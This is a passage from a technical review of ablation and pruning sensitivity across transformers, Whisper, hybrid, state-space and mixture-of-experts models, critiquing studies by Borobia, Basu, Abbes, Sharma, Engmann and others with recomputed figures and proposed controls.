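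Results at different text lengths fit this account. Gemma needed 76 tokens (30%) of a 256-token text and 504 (25%) of a 2,048-token text. A head that attended to only a few useful words wouldn't need such a steady share. If layer 0 has many heads that average broadly, this could also explain Llama's first-layer result in the sampling experiment, since replacing a broad average with one random token creates a lot of noise. Repeating the single-layer test on Gemma with rescaled weights would show whether the explanation holds for layer 0 specifically.

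Gemma 2 9B, a later model in the same family, needed only 12 tokens without any rescaling, so the family name is a poor guide to sensitivity. The two models differ in at least four relevant ways. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each sublayer as well as its input, caps its attention scores, shares each key and value head between two query heads, and, at the 9B size, was trained partly to imitate a larger model. Mudarisov and colleagues don't claim to know which change caused the difference in sensitivity. Their layer-by-layer scan also covers only the older Gemma, so the first layer of Gemma 2 could still be its most sensitive.

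### Profiles that move with the text

The same model can have different profiles on different texts. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026), in *DepthKV*, studied the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them for each new token. They discarded the cached tokens that had received the least attention from one layer at a time, and had Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B summarise long documents. They scored each summary with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

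Discarding tokens in a few layers of each model sharply lowered the score, but which layers these were depended on both the model and the set of documents. In some other layers, discarding tokens did no harm or even raised the score. A permutation test, which checks how often random reshuffling would produce differences this large, confirmed that the layers differ, but it does not show that the models do. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer rescaled every curve to the same average and spread before plotting it, so readers can compare where the peaks fall but not how high they are.

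If a model's most sensitive layer changes between scientific papers and government reports, then finding different layers in models from two families on one set of texts is weak evidence that architecture caused the difference. The difference between models has to be larger than the difference between texts within each model.

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer removed 60% of Gemma 7B's whole cache, either uniformly or by leaving the two middle layers untouched and pruning the others more heavily. Compared with uniform pruning, sparing the middle layers raised the score on scientific papers from 26.8 to 28.5 but lowered it on government reports from 26.8 to 23.2.

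Summary length may also affect these profiles. When pruning a layer lowered the score, it also tended to shorten the summaries, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.99 on two sets of documents. A summary that stops early shares fewer words with the reference even if its content is good. Some of the sensitive layers may therefore affect when the model stops writing more than how well it understands the document.

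### Size and the number of heads

Larger models usually seem less sensitive to losing one head, but they also have more heads. The first OLMo model with 1 billion parameters has 16 heads in each of 16 layers, or 256 in total. The 7-billion version has 32 in each of 32 layers, or 1,024. One head is therefore a sixteenth of a layer's heads in the small model and a thirty-second in the large one, and its share of the whole network's heads is four times smaller in the large model. If the heads in a layer contribute equally, removing one would do half as much damage in the large model, even if both models depended equally on that layer.

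The number of heads could also explain much of the pattern in Rivière and Trott's Pythia experiment, where the larger model had 16 times as many heads and lost about a thirtieth as much. An experiment could separate the two effects by removing the same share of heads from each model, such as one head per layer from the small OLMo and two from the large one.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, removed single heads from models in six series: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo. They used passages that each model had memorised. Given 32 tokens from its training data, the model could reproduce the next 32 exactly. They then replaced one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and counted how the reproduced passage changed. (Their printed formula counts tokens that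 stay the same, so it must be reversed to measure importance.)

This unusual replacement makes model sizes harder to compare. The values of different heads are in unrelated coordinates, so their average has little meaning, and it also shrinks as the number of heads grows. If the heads' outputs are unrelated and equally large, the average of 15 heads is 26% as large as a single head's output, and the average of 31 is 18% as large. The method is therefore closer to zero ablation in the larger model.

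Chen and colleagues ranked the heads in each model and looked at the top 20% for each kind of text. In the first OLMo series, 2 of the 256 heads in the 1B model (0.8%) were in the top 20% for every kind of text, a nearly equal share to the 10 of 1,024 (1.0%) in the 7B model. The second series shows no steady trend with size, with 4.7% at 1B, 0.3% at 7B, 0.4% at 13B and 3.1% at 32B. These shares don't measure how much damage ablating each head does, because the top 20% is the same fraction of every model's heads, however sensitive the model is.

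Chen and colleagues also averaged the importance of the heads in each layer of each model and compared the resulting profiles. Models in the same series had similar profiles regardless of size, with an average similarity close to 0.9 in Pythia. The three OLMo generations also resembled each other. Other series were less alike, and StarCoder was the furthest from the rest. Pythia's developers trained all its sizes on the same data in the same order, so the similarity among them is fairly good evidence that size alone doesn't change the general shape of the profile, at least for heads and memorised text.

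The evidence for differences between families is weaker. Each model had to be tested on passages from its own training data, so the text changed along with the family. StarCoder, for example, was trained and tested only on code. The cache experiments suggest that its unusual profile may be due to the text.

### Candidate causes

Except for models of different sizes within a series such as Pythia, the dense models in these comparisons differ in many ways at once. None of the experiments trained two models that differed in only one design choice and compared their sensitivity. The existing results can still rule out some explanations.

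**Width.** Wider models tolerated more pruning of layer 0, and Basu and colleagues suggest that redundancy in these models makes errors shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$. This would happen if the useful contributions to an output pointed the same way and grew in proportion to $d$, while random errors partly cancelled and grew only as $\sqrt{d}$. The relative error would then fall by a factor of 2.3 between GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If the useful contributions also had random signs, both would grow at the same rate and width wouldn't help. Width also can't explain the gap between Mistral and Qwen3-8B, which are equally wide. The fragility index doesn't match the theory either, because it uses $1/d$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

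**Placement of normalisation.** Most current models normalise only the copy of the stream that each sublayer reads, an arrangement called pre-norm. The original transformer instead normalised the stream itself after each addition, which is called post-norm:

$$h_{\text{next}} = \text{norm}(h + f(h))$$

Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every sublayer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. In a pre-norm model, the stream has length 8 when it reaches the 64th sublayer, so that sublayer adds a vector only an eighth as long as the stream. Later sublayers therefore change the stream's direction less, and deleting one of them should do less harm. In a post-norm model, if sublayer outputs stay as large as the rescaled stream, each normalisation shrinks everything written so far by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. An early contribution shrinks to 1/32 of its original size after ten more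 sublayers, so the last sublayers should be the most sensitive to deletion.

This could explain why pre-norm models tolerate the loss of many deep layers, but it can't explain the contrasts between Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which all use pre-norm. The first generation of OLMo normalises each sublayer's input, while the second and third normalise its output before adding it to the residual stream. Chen and colleagues found that their head profiles remained similar, which suggests that the placement of normalisation didn't determine those profiles, though OLMo's developers changed other things too. A direct test would be to train the same small model both ways on the same data, then delete one layer at a time from each version.

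GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, whereas Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo all use rotary encoding. This may contribute to the difference in sensitivity to ablation between GPT-2 and the newer models, though they also differ in size, training data and much else. Position encoding can't explain why the newer models differ from each other.

**Grouped-query attention.** Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B share keys and values to the same degree, yet their results under the simplified score were the furthest apart of any two dense models. Gemma 2 9B uses sharing and Gemma 7B doesn't, so sharing could have contributed to their different results. StarCoder shares more than any of these models, with one key head and one value head per layer. It also uses learned position embeddings and was trained on code, so any of these differences could explain its unusual profile.

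The differences between Mistral and Qwen3-8B could still plausibly come from the training data, the length of training, or query-key normalisation, which only Qwen3-8B has. Researchers can't rule out the effect of the data by comparing released models, because Mistral hasn't disclosed its training data. They could do so by training pairs of small models. Karbevski and Mijoski's experiments with about 120 million parameters show that this is feasible, and deleting each layer afterwards would take very little extra computing.

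### Two profiles in one speech model

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-small allows a comparison in which many of these factors stay fixed. Its encoder processes the audio and its decoder writes the transcript. Both have 12 layers, the same width and the same placement of normalisation, and OpenAI trained them together. In *Pruning as Regularization*, Irigoyen, Söhler and Kirkedal (2025) removed the smallest half of the weights in four layers at a time and measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 words of the correct transcript. The intact model scored 11.64 on a set of difficult recordings. The table shows the change in percentage points.

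| Layers pruned | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | +1.25 | +67.50 |
| 5–8 | +0.20 | +0.99 |
| 9–12 | −1.72 | +8.90 |

Like language models, the decoder is very fragile at the start, robust in the middle and somewhat fragile at the end. The encoder becomes less sensitive with depth, and pruning its last layers even improves the transcripts. The two share the same width, normalisation and training, so these factors don't determine the sensitivity profile. The end of the decoder may be fragile because it has to produce next-word probabilities, which the encoder doesn't do.

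Whether the encoder or the decoder tolerated pruning better depended on the type of module. Removing half of the weights in self-attention, with which each half of the model reads its own sequence, raised the error rate by 1.42 points in the encoder but lowered it by 2.38 in the decoder. Pruning the MLPs to 40% sparsity slightly lowered the error rate in the encoder but raised it to 52.63 in the decoder. Irigoyen and colleagues chose which results to highlight using the same recordings on which they report error rates, which can exaggerate improvements. However, pruning decoder self-attention also lowered the error rate on two other sets of recordings, from 6.43 to 5.79 and from 20.99 to 18.45.

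Irigoyen and colleagues attribute the decoder's fragility to accumulating mistakes, since each word it produces becomes input for the next, whereas the encoder processes the whole recording at once. This probably contributes, but the decoder's middle layers also run for every word, and ablating them does little harm. They suggest that the early layers are so fragile because of cross-attention, through which the decoder receives the encoder's output. Their own compressed model makes this doubtful, because removing 45% of its cross-attention weights, along with many others, raised the error rate only to 11.84. They had to prune the early decoder MLPs much more lightly, at 25%, so the MLPs are more likely the source of the fragility, as in the first layers of GPT-2 small.

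Whisper's encoder and decoder aren't perfectly matched. A decoder layer has about a third more weights than an encoder layer because of cross-attention, and the two encode positions differently. The decoder can attend only to earlier words, while the encoder attends in both directions. Pilot tests on three other speech models found still different patterns, but Irigoyen and colleagues haven't published the numbers.

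## Measuring hybrid, state-space and mixture-of-experts models

In any dense transformer, experimenters can remove heads, MLPs or layers. Many newer models replace softmax attention in some layers or split each MLP into many smaller networks. This changes what experimenters can remove and makes sensitivity figures harder to compare with those for dense models.

### Fixed-size states and experts

A softmax head keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. State-space layers and linear attention instead keep a matrix of fixed size, called the state, and update it at each token. In its simplest form, the update is

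$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

where $S_t$ is the state, $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the current token's query, key and value, and $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $a_t$ is 0.9 at every step, what a token wrote shrinks to 35% of its size after ten more tokens. Mamba-2, a state-space layer, uses an update of this form with different names for the vectors. Gated DeltaNet, a kind of linear attention, also erases what the state holds for the current key before writing something new. Linear attention has no softmax, so a query of zero gives an output of zero. Zeroing $W_Q$ therefore silences a linear-attention head instead of making it average its values.

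A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP with many smaller MLPs, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the $k$ with the highest scores run:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its router weight. An experimenter can remove an expert for a single token or for all tokens, and can either leave it unreplaced or let the router select a substitute.

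### Two small hybrids

Borobia and colleagues studied two hybrid models. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, every fourth of the 24 layers uses softmax attention and the other 18 use Gated DeltaNet. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 blocks runs a Mamba-2 path and an attention path in parallel. The researchers removed every instance of one of the model's two mechanisms, then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on several tests. The rise in loss is calculated from their figures.

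| Model | Removed | Perplexity | Factor | Rise in loss (nats) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | nothing | 7.6 | – | – | 48.9% | 74.2% | 51.6% | 35% |
| | linear attention | 268,337 | 35,200 | 10.5 | 25.0% | 26.1% | 26.8% | 0% |
| | softmax attention | 625 | 82 | 4.4 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | nothing | 5.6 | – | – | 56.8% | 73.6% | 51.2% | 40% |
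| | state-space paths | 295 | 53 | 4.0 | 22.4% | 21.1% | 26.5% | 3% |
| | attention paths | 17.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 36.9% | 0% |

MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) have four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. GSM8K contains mathematics problems that the model must work out in writing.

Both models clearly depend on both mechanisms. Accuracy can't show which matters more, because most scores fall to chance whichever mechanism is ablated. Perplexity does differ between the two ablations, and Borobia and colleagues conclude that the linear-attention or state-space pathway contributes most to predicting the next token.

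HellaSwag is the only test on which the models keep some ability without softmax attention. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common sense depends more on the recurrent pathway, but the test's format could also explain the result. HellaSwag is usually scored by the probability the model assigns to each ending, which is close to what perplexity measures. MMLU usually requires matching an answer to a letter, and attention may be needed mainly for that matching.

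They also call TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the benchmark most robust to ablation. But the intact models score only 28.5% and 22.3% on it, which leaves little room for their scores to fall.

### Layer 0 and the random controls

One ablation of Qwen skips 18 whole linear-attention layers, including their MLPs, and the other skips six softmax-attention layers. Per layer removed, loss rises by 0.58 nats for linear attention and 0.74 for softmax attention. These averages are rough, especially since the perplexity of 268,337 without the linear-attention layers is about what uniform guessing over Qwen3.5's roughly 250,000 tokens would give. Still, the factors of 35,200 and 82 don't show that a linear-attention layer matters more than a softmax one.

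Layer 0 may matter even more than the number of layers. It uses linear attention, so it is lost when all the linear layers are removed but not when all the softmax layers are. As a control, Borobia and colleagues removed six randomly chosen layers from Qwen in each of five trials. The one trial that removed layer 0 gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. Removing layer 0 and five other layers was nearly as harmful as removing all 18 linear layers, with a difference of only 0.27 nats. One trial isn't much evidence, but it suggests that layer 0 could account for most of the asymmetry in Qwen. Removing only the other 17 linear layers would test this.

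The same trial distorts the comparison with the controls. The five trials have an average perplexity of 41,154, which is 66 times the 625 from removing the softmax layers. Borobia and colleagues take this as a sign that removing one mechanism can do less damage than removing random layers, though they warn about the high variance. Without the trial that included layer 0, removing the six softmax layers does more damage than removing six random ones (625 against about 350). Averaging the loss instead of the perplexity would make the result less dependent on a single trial. If the other four trials were all near 350, the average loss would correspond to a perplexity of about 1,250.

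Removing 18 random layers gave an average perplexity of 1,748,920, about 6.5 times the perplexity after removing the 18 linear layers. At either perplexity, a model is no better than guessing, so the difference is weak evidence about redundancy.

This also weakens the comparison with a pure transformer. Borobia and colleagues removed random layers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose 24 layers all use softmax attention.

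| Layers removed | Hybrid, average factor | Transformer, average factor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 24 | 5,398 | 640,850 |
| 18 of 24 | 229,408 | 4,701,068 |

They suggest that the hybrid tolerates removal better because the surviving mechanism in neighbouring layers partly compensates. However, trials that include layer 0 probably dominate both six-layer averages. If layer 0 came up twice for the transformer and once for the hybrid, the transformer's average would roughly double. Chance of that kind can't explain a 119-fold gap, but a more fragile layer 0 in Qwen2.5 could. The hybrid's four trials without layer 0 averaged about 46 times its intact perplexity, and the same figure for the transformer would be much more informative than its overall average. The two models also come from different generations, so their training differs.

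Falcon allows a cleaner comparison of the two mechanisms than Qwen because each ablation removes one path from all 36 blocks, including the first, and leaves every MLP in place. Removing the state-space paths raises the loss about 3.4 times as much as removing attention (4.0 nats against 1.2). This factor is much smaller than Qwen's, but it is better evidence that the recurrent pathway matters more for perplexity. A difference in the size of the two paths could still explain part of the gap in loss.

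### Early, middle and late layers

Borobia and colleagues also removed each path from one third of Falcon's blocks at a time. They didn't run this test on Qwen or report perplexity for it.

| Path removed | Third | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.8% | 73.6% | 51.2% | 40% |
| State-space | early | 25.5% | 29.4% | 27.4% | 2% |
| State-space | middle | 45.4% | 59.2% | 45.7% | 28% |
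| State-space | late | 53.8% | 67.6% | 48.5% | 16% |
| Attention | early | 27.8% | 24.4% | 44.2% | 4% |
| Attention | middle | 44.1% | 55.5% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Attention | late | 55.3% | 65.9% | 49.2% | 26% |

The early third matters most for both paths, as in most dense models. Removing early attention brings MMLU and ARC-Challenge close to chance but leaves HellaSwag at 44.2%, which again fits the idea that MMLU and ARC-Challenge need attention because of their format. The early third includes the first state-space path, the most damaging single path to remove in this model. Repeating the test while keeping the first block intact would show how much the rest of the early third contributes.

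Borobia and colleagues report that removing attention from the middle third of the model eliminates correct answers on GSM8K. The tests used only 50 problems, so the 4% score after removing early attention represents just two correct answers. The comparison with the middle state-space paths is more convincing. Removing those paths leaves the MMLU score about as high as removing middle attention does, but the model still solves 14 of the 50 GSM8K problems. Mathematics therefore seems to need middle attention in particular, although the length of the written answers may exaggerate the effect.

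When Qwen's layers were removed one at a time, softmax layer 15 caused the largest average drop on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, followed by linear layer 0. Softmax layers 3 and 7 also ranked high, so half of the model's six softmax layers are among its most sensitive layers, the opposite of what the perplexities for whole groups alone would suggest.

How much a layer changes the stream is somewhat indicative of its sensitivity. In Qwen, layer 0 changes the stream by 1.98 times the stream's own length, while the other layers average 0.50 for linear attention and 0.59 for softmax attention. The size of this change correlates with the drop in accuracy at 0.55 in Qwen and 0.27 in Falcon. With only 24 layers, an outlier like layer 0 could produce much of Qwen's correlation. A measure based on the logit lens did not correlate with the drop in either model. By that measure, Falcon's state-space path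 has its largest effect in the late layers, where removing it does little harm to most accuracy scores.

### Pruning hybrids and Mamba

Basu and colleagues pruned hybrids instead of removing whole mechanisms. Qwen3.5-2B is almost certainly a hybrid, although they label it a transformer. Their list of its components includes in_proj_z, a Gated DeltaNet matrix with no counterpart in ordinary softmax attention. The model also has 24 layers, like the Qwen3.5-0.8B hybrid.

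With that correction, the two hybrids degraded the least of the six models under the simplified score. The other hybrid, LFM2-2.6B, combines attention with short convolutions (weighted sums over a few neighbouring tokens). Its perplexity rose sevenfold, compared with threefold for Qwen3.5-2B and 11-fold for Mistral 7B, the best of the dense models. Basu and colleagues call LFM2 the most resilient model, although Qwen3.5-2B does better in their own table. They suggest that overlap between convolution and attention reduces the damage in LFM2.

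Mistral ranks ahead of Qwen3.5-2B on the calibrated score, and there is no calibrated score for LFM2-2.6B, so it would be premature to conclude that hybrids are easier to prune. The hybrids also have no special advantage in layer 0, where their catastrophe thresholds τ (0.80 for LFM2 and 0.60 for Qwen3.5-2B) are no higher than those of Qwen3-8B and Mistral.

Pruning one type of matrix at a time gives different results from removing whole mechanisms. When the calibrated score was used to remove half the weights, the most sensitive type in Qwen3.5-2B was the MLP's down-projection (a perplexity rise of 0.98) and the least sensitive was in_proj_z (0.27). In LFM2.5-1.2B, a smaller relative of LFM2-2.6B, the most sensitive was the MLP's first matrix (11.0) and the least sensitive was the convolution's output matrix (3.0). This doesn't contradict Borobia and colleagues' result, because a recurrent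 or convolutional layer can be essential and still work after one of its matrices loses the half of its weights that contributes least.

The most extreme result comes from Mamba-370M, which has no softmax attention. Under the simplified score, pruning its output projection raised perplexity by about $10^{13}$, while pruning the projection that sets how fast the state decays raised it by 0.8. The output projection has 16 times as many weights, but most of the $10^{13}$ increase comes from removing the wrong weights, as with the value matrix in Mistral but far more severely. When Basu and colleagues used a calibrated score, removing half the weights throughout the model gave a perplexity of only 27.0. This casts doubt on their suggestion that the large increase means state-space models need fundamentally different compression methods.

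### Layers a model needs and layers that fine-tuning changes

Researchers also rank layers by how much each one changes during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a new task. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) tested whether this gives the same ranking as ablation. They measured each layer's "necessity", the rise in loss when the model skips that layer. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small add-on for chosen weight matrices, and measured each layer's "plasticity", the size of its update. The table shows the rank correlation between necessity and plasticity, averaged over ten tasks, and the first layer's share of the total rise in loss from removing each layer in turn.

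| Model | Correlation | First layer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.74 | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.48 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.62 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.01 | 61% |
| Mamba 130M | +0.22 | 30% |
| Mamba 370M | +0.22 | 29% |
| Mamba 790M | +0.25 | 9% |
| Mamba 2.8B | +0.28 | 7% |

In the three smaller Llama models, the layers that change most in fine-tuning tend to be the ones whose ablation does the least damage. Ablation does the most damage near the input, while fine-tuning changes the layers near the output most. In the 70B model, how much a layer changes is unrelated to how much damage its ablation does. The Qwen3 models show a similar pattern, with negative correlations between the two measures up to 14B (−0.06 to −0.47) and a correlation of +0.07 at 32B. The size of a fine-tuning update is therefore a poor substitute for ablation in any of these transformers.

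Two controls support the result for the smaller models. The correlations stay negative when Abbes and colleagues leave out layer 0, so that layer isn't solely responsible. They also stay negative when all the weights are trained instead of only the LoRA adapters. The researchers didn't run this second control on the 70B model.

The contrast with Mamba holds at similar sizes, but a correlation of about 0.25 is weak. The correlation disappears in Falcon-Mamba-7B (−0.02), so large models of both kinds have correlations near zero. RWKV6-3B, another recurrent model, has the strongest correlation, at +0.54.

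The larger Mamba models depend on their first layer far less than Llama does. Part of the difference may be that skipping one Mamba layer removes less of the model, since a Mamba layer has no separate MLP and Mamba 2.8B has 64 layers where Llama 3.2 3B has 28. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 7% and 49%. Skipping the first two Mamba layers together would test whether one compensates for the loss of the other.

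Abbes and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that each Mamba layer reads the current token directly, so no layer has a special role in introducing the input. But Mamba layers read the residual stream, as transformer layers do, and only the first layer receives the bare embedding. Abbes and colleagues also cite the decay of Mamba's state, but that decay happens across tokens, not layers. Neither argument explains why the first layer should matter less, so the cause remains open.

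They also compared blocks within one hybrid, Zamba2-2.7B, which has 45 Mamba blocks and nine blocks with attention. The attention blocks are 16.7% of the layers and receive 36.3% of the LoRA updates, but removing them one at a time accounts for only 10.4% of the total damage. This looks like Borobia and colleagues' finding that the recurrent part matters more, and it has the same weakness, which is that the Mamba group includes the first layer (the first attention block comes at position 6). If that layer caused 30% of the damage, as in the smallest Mamba, the other Mamba blocks would average 1.4% each, close to the attention blocks' 1.2%.

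### Removing experts

For mixture-of-experts models, two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the last layers. In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 layers with 256 experts each and uses eight experts per token. They ranked each layer's experts by the overall size of their weights and barred the router from choosing the smallest. They had the masked model translate programs from one programming language to another. A translation passed if it was close enough to the unmasked model's, so the test measures how much the output changed, not whether it was correct.

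Sharma and colleagues barred 40% of the experts in one region of layers at a time. Of 100 translations, 64 passed when the region was the early layers (0–9), 67 when it was the middle layers (10–29) and 80 when it was the late layers (30–39). They conclude that the early and middle layers are fragile and the late layers are tolerant.

The early and late regions can be compared directly because each has ten layers. The middle region has twenty, so it lost twice as many experts. It had 33 failures with 2,040 experts barred, while the late region had 20 with 1,020, so the middle layers look slightly more tolerant per expert. A larger test on 300 prompts doesn't clearly separate the two regions either. With 40% of the late experts already barred, barring another 250 experts in layers 20–29 reduced the number of passing translations by 13, and barring another 260 in the late layers reduced it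 by 8. Such differences are within the noise, since passes rose from 226 to 241 when the share of late experts barred increased from 48% to 50%.

There is better evidence that depth matters overall. Barring 30% of the experts in every layer, 3,040 in total, left 150 of 300 translations passing. Barring 4,080 experts on a schedule that extended downward from the late layers left 213 passing. On 500 new prompts, barring half the experts in just the last five layers left 419 passing.

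Sharma and colleagues suggest that late experts are interchangeable because the router spreads its choices almost evenly among them. But routing is also diffuse in the early layers, which are fragile. Another possible explanation is that the researchers always barred the experts with the smallest weights, and such experts may contribute less in late layers. Barring the same number of randomly chosen experts would test this.

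One of their smaller experiments suggests that weight size is a poor basis for choosing which experts to exclude. When the model ran only the six experts the router weighted highest for each token, instead of eight, all 100 translations still passed. When the 30% of experts with the smallest weights were excluded throughout the model, 63 passed. If an expert's weight size were unrelated to how often it is used, this exclusion would replace about 2.4 of each token's eight experts, close to the two dropped in the first test.

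Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied OLMoE, which has 16 layers with 64 experts each and uses eight experts per token. They zeroed the active experts with the highest router weights at one layer and one token at a time, without substituting other experts, and measured the change in loss at that token. They did this for 500 tokens in each of six layers.

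| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

The figures are average rises in loss, in nats. The last layer is by far the most sensitive, but only for some tokens. With seven experts removed there, the median rise is below 0.02 nats, but for one token in twenty the loss rises by at least 2.6 nats, enough to divide the probability of the correct token by about 14. In the other layers tested, the corresponding threshold is at most 0.7 nats.

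The two studies don't contradict each other, because they differ in almost every respect.

| | Qwen3.6 masking | OLMoE audit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts removed | smallest weights | highest router weights |
| Substitutes | yes | no |
| Tokens affected | all | one at a time |
| Late layers tested | 30–39 of 0–39 | 15 of 0–15 |
| Measure | similarity of whole outputs | loss at the affected token |

Substituting another expert can alone make a large difference to the output. Suppose three experts have router weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and outputs of 4, 2 and 3, and the top two run. The intact output is 2.6. Zeroing the first expert's output reduces this to 0.6. If the router can't choose that expert, the other two run, their weights rise to 0.6 and 0.4, and the output is 2.4.

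The OLMoE measurement also leaves out part of the damage from early layers. An error at one token in layer 0 changes the keys and values that later tokens attend to, but Engmann and colleagues record the loss only at that token. They capture the full effect of an error in the last layer, because no later attention can carry it to other tokens. In the Qwen3.6 experiment, early errors occur at every token and pass through all the later layers, which should make early layers look more sensitive.

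We also can't tell whether OLMoE's late layers are fragile as a group, since this test didn't include layers 10 to 14. The researchers removed experts progressively only in OLMoE. In OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they also tested whether routing statistics predict which active expert matters most for a token. None of four common statistics, such as how often the router selects an expert, did so reliably in any of the three models.

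The expert's router weight for the specific token did slightly better in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. But this result is less secure than Engmann and colleagues present it. They dismissed a similar result in Qwen1.5-MoE because it was not significant at the corrected threshold on a second test, which is less affected by a few extreme tokens. The OLMoE result is not significant on that test either (p = 0.019, against a threshold of 0.01).

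OLMoE is small enough for a direct experiment to settle the question about late layers. The experiment would remove the same experts in each of the model's 16 layers, with and without substitutes, for single tokens and for whole texts. It would also measure the loss on all later tokens.
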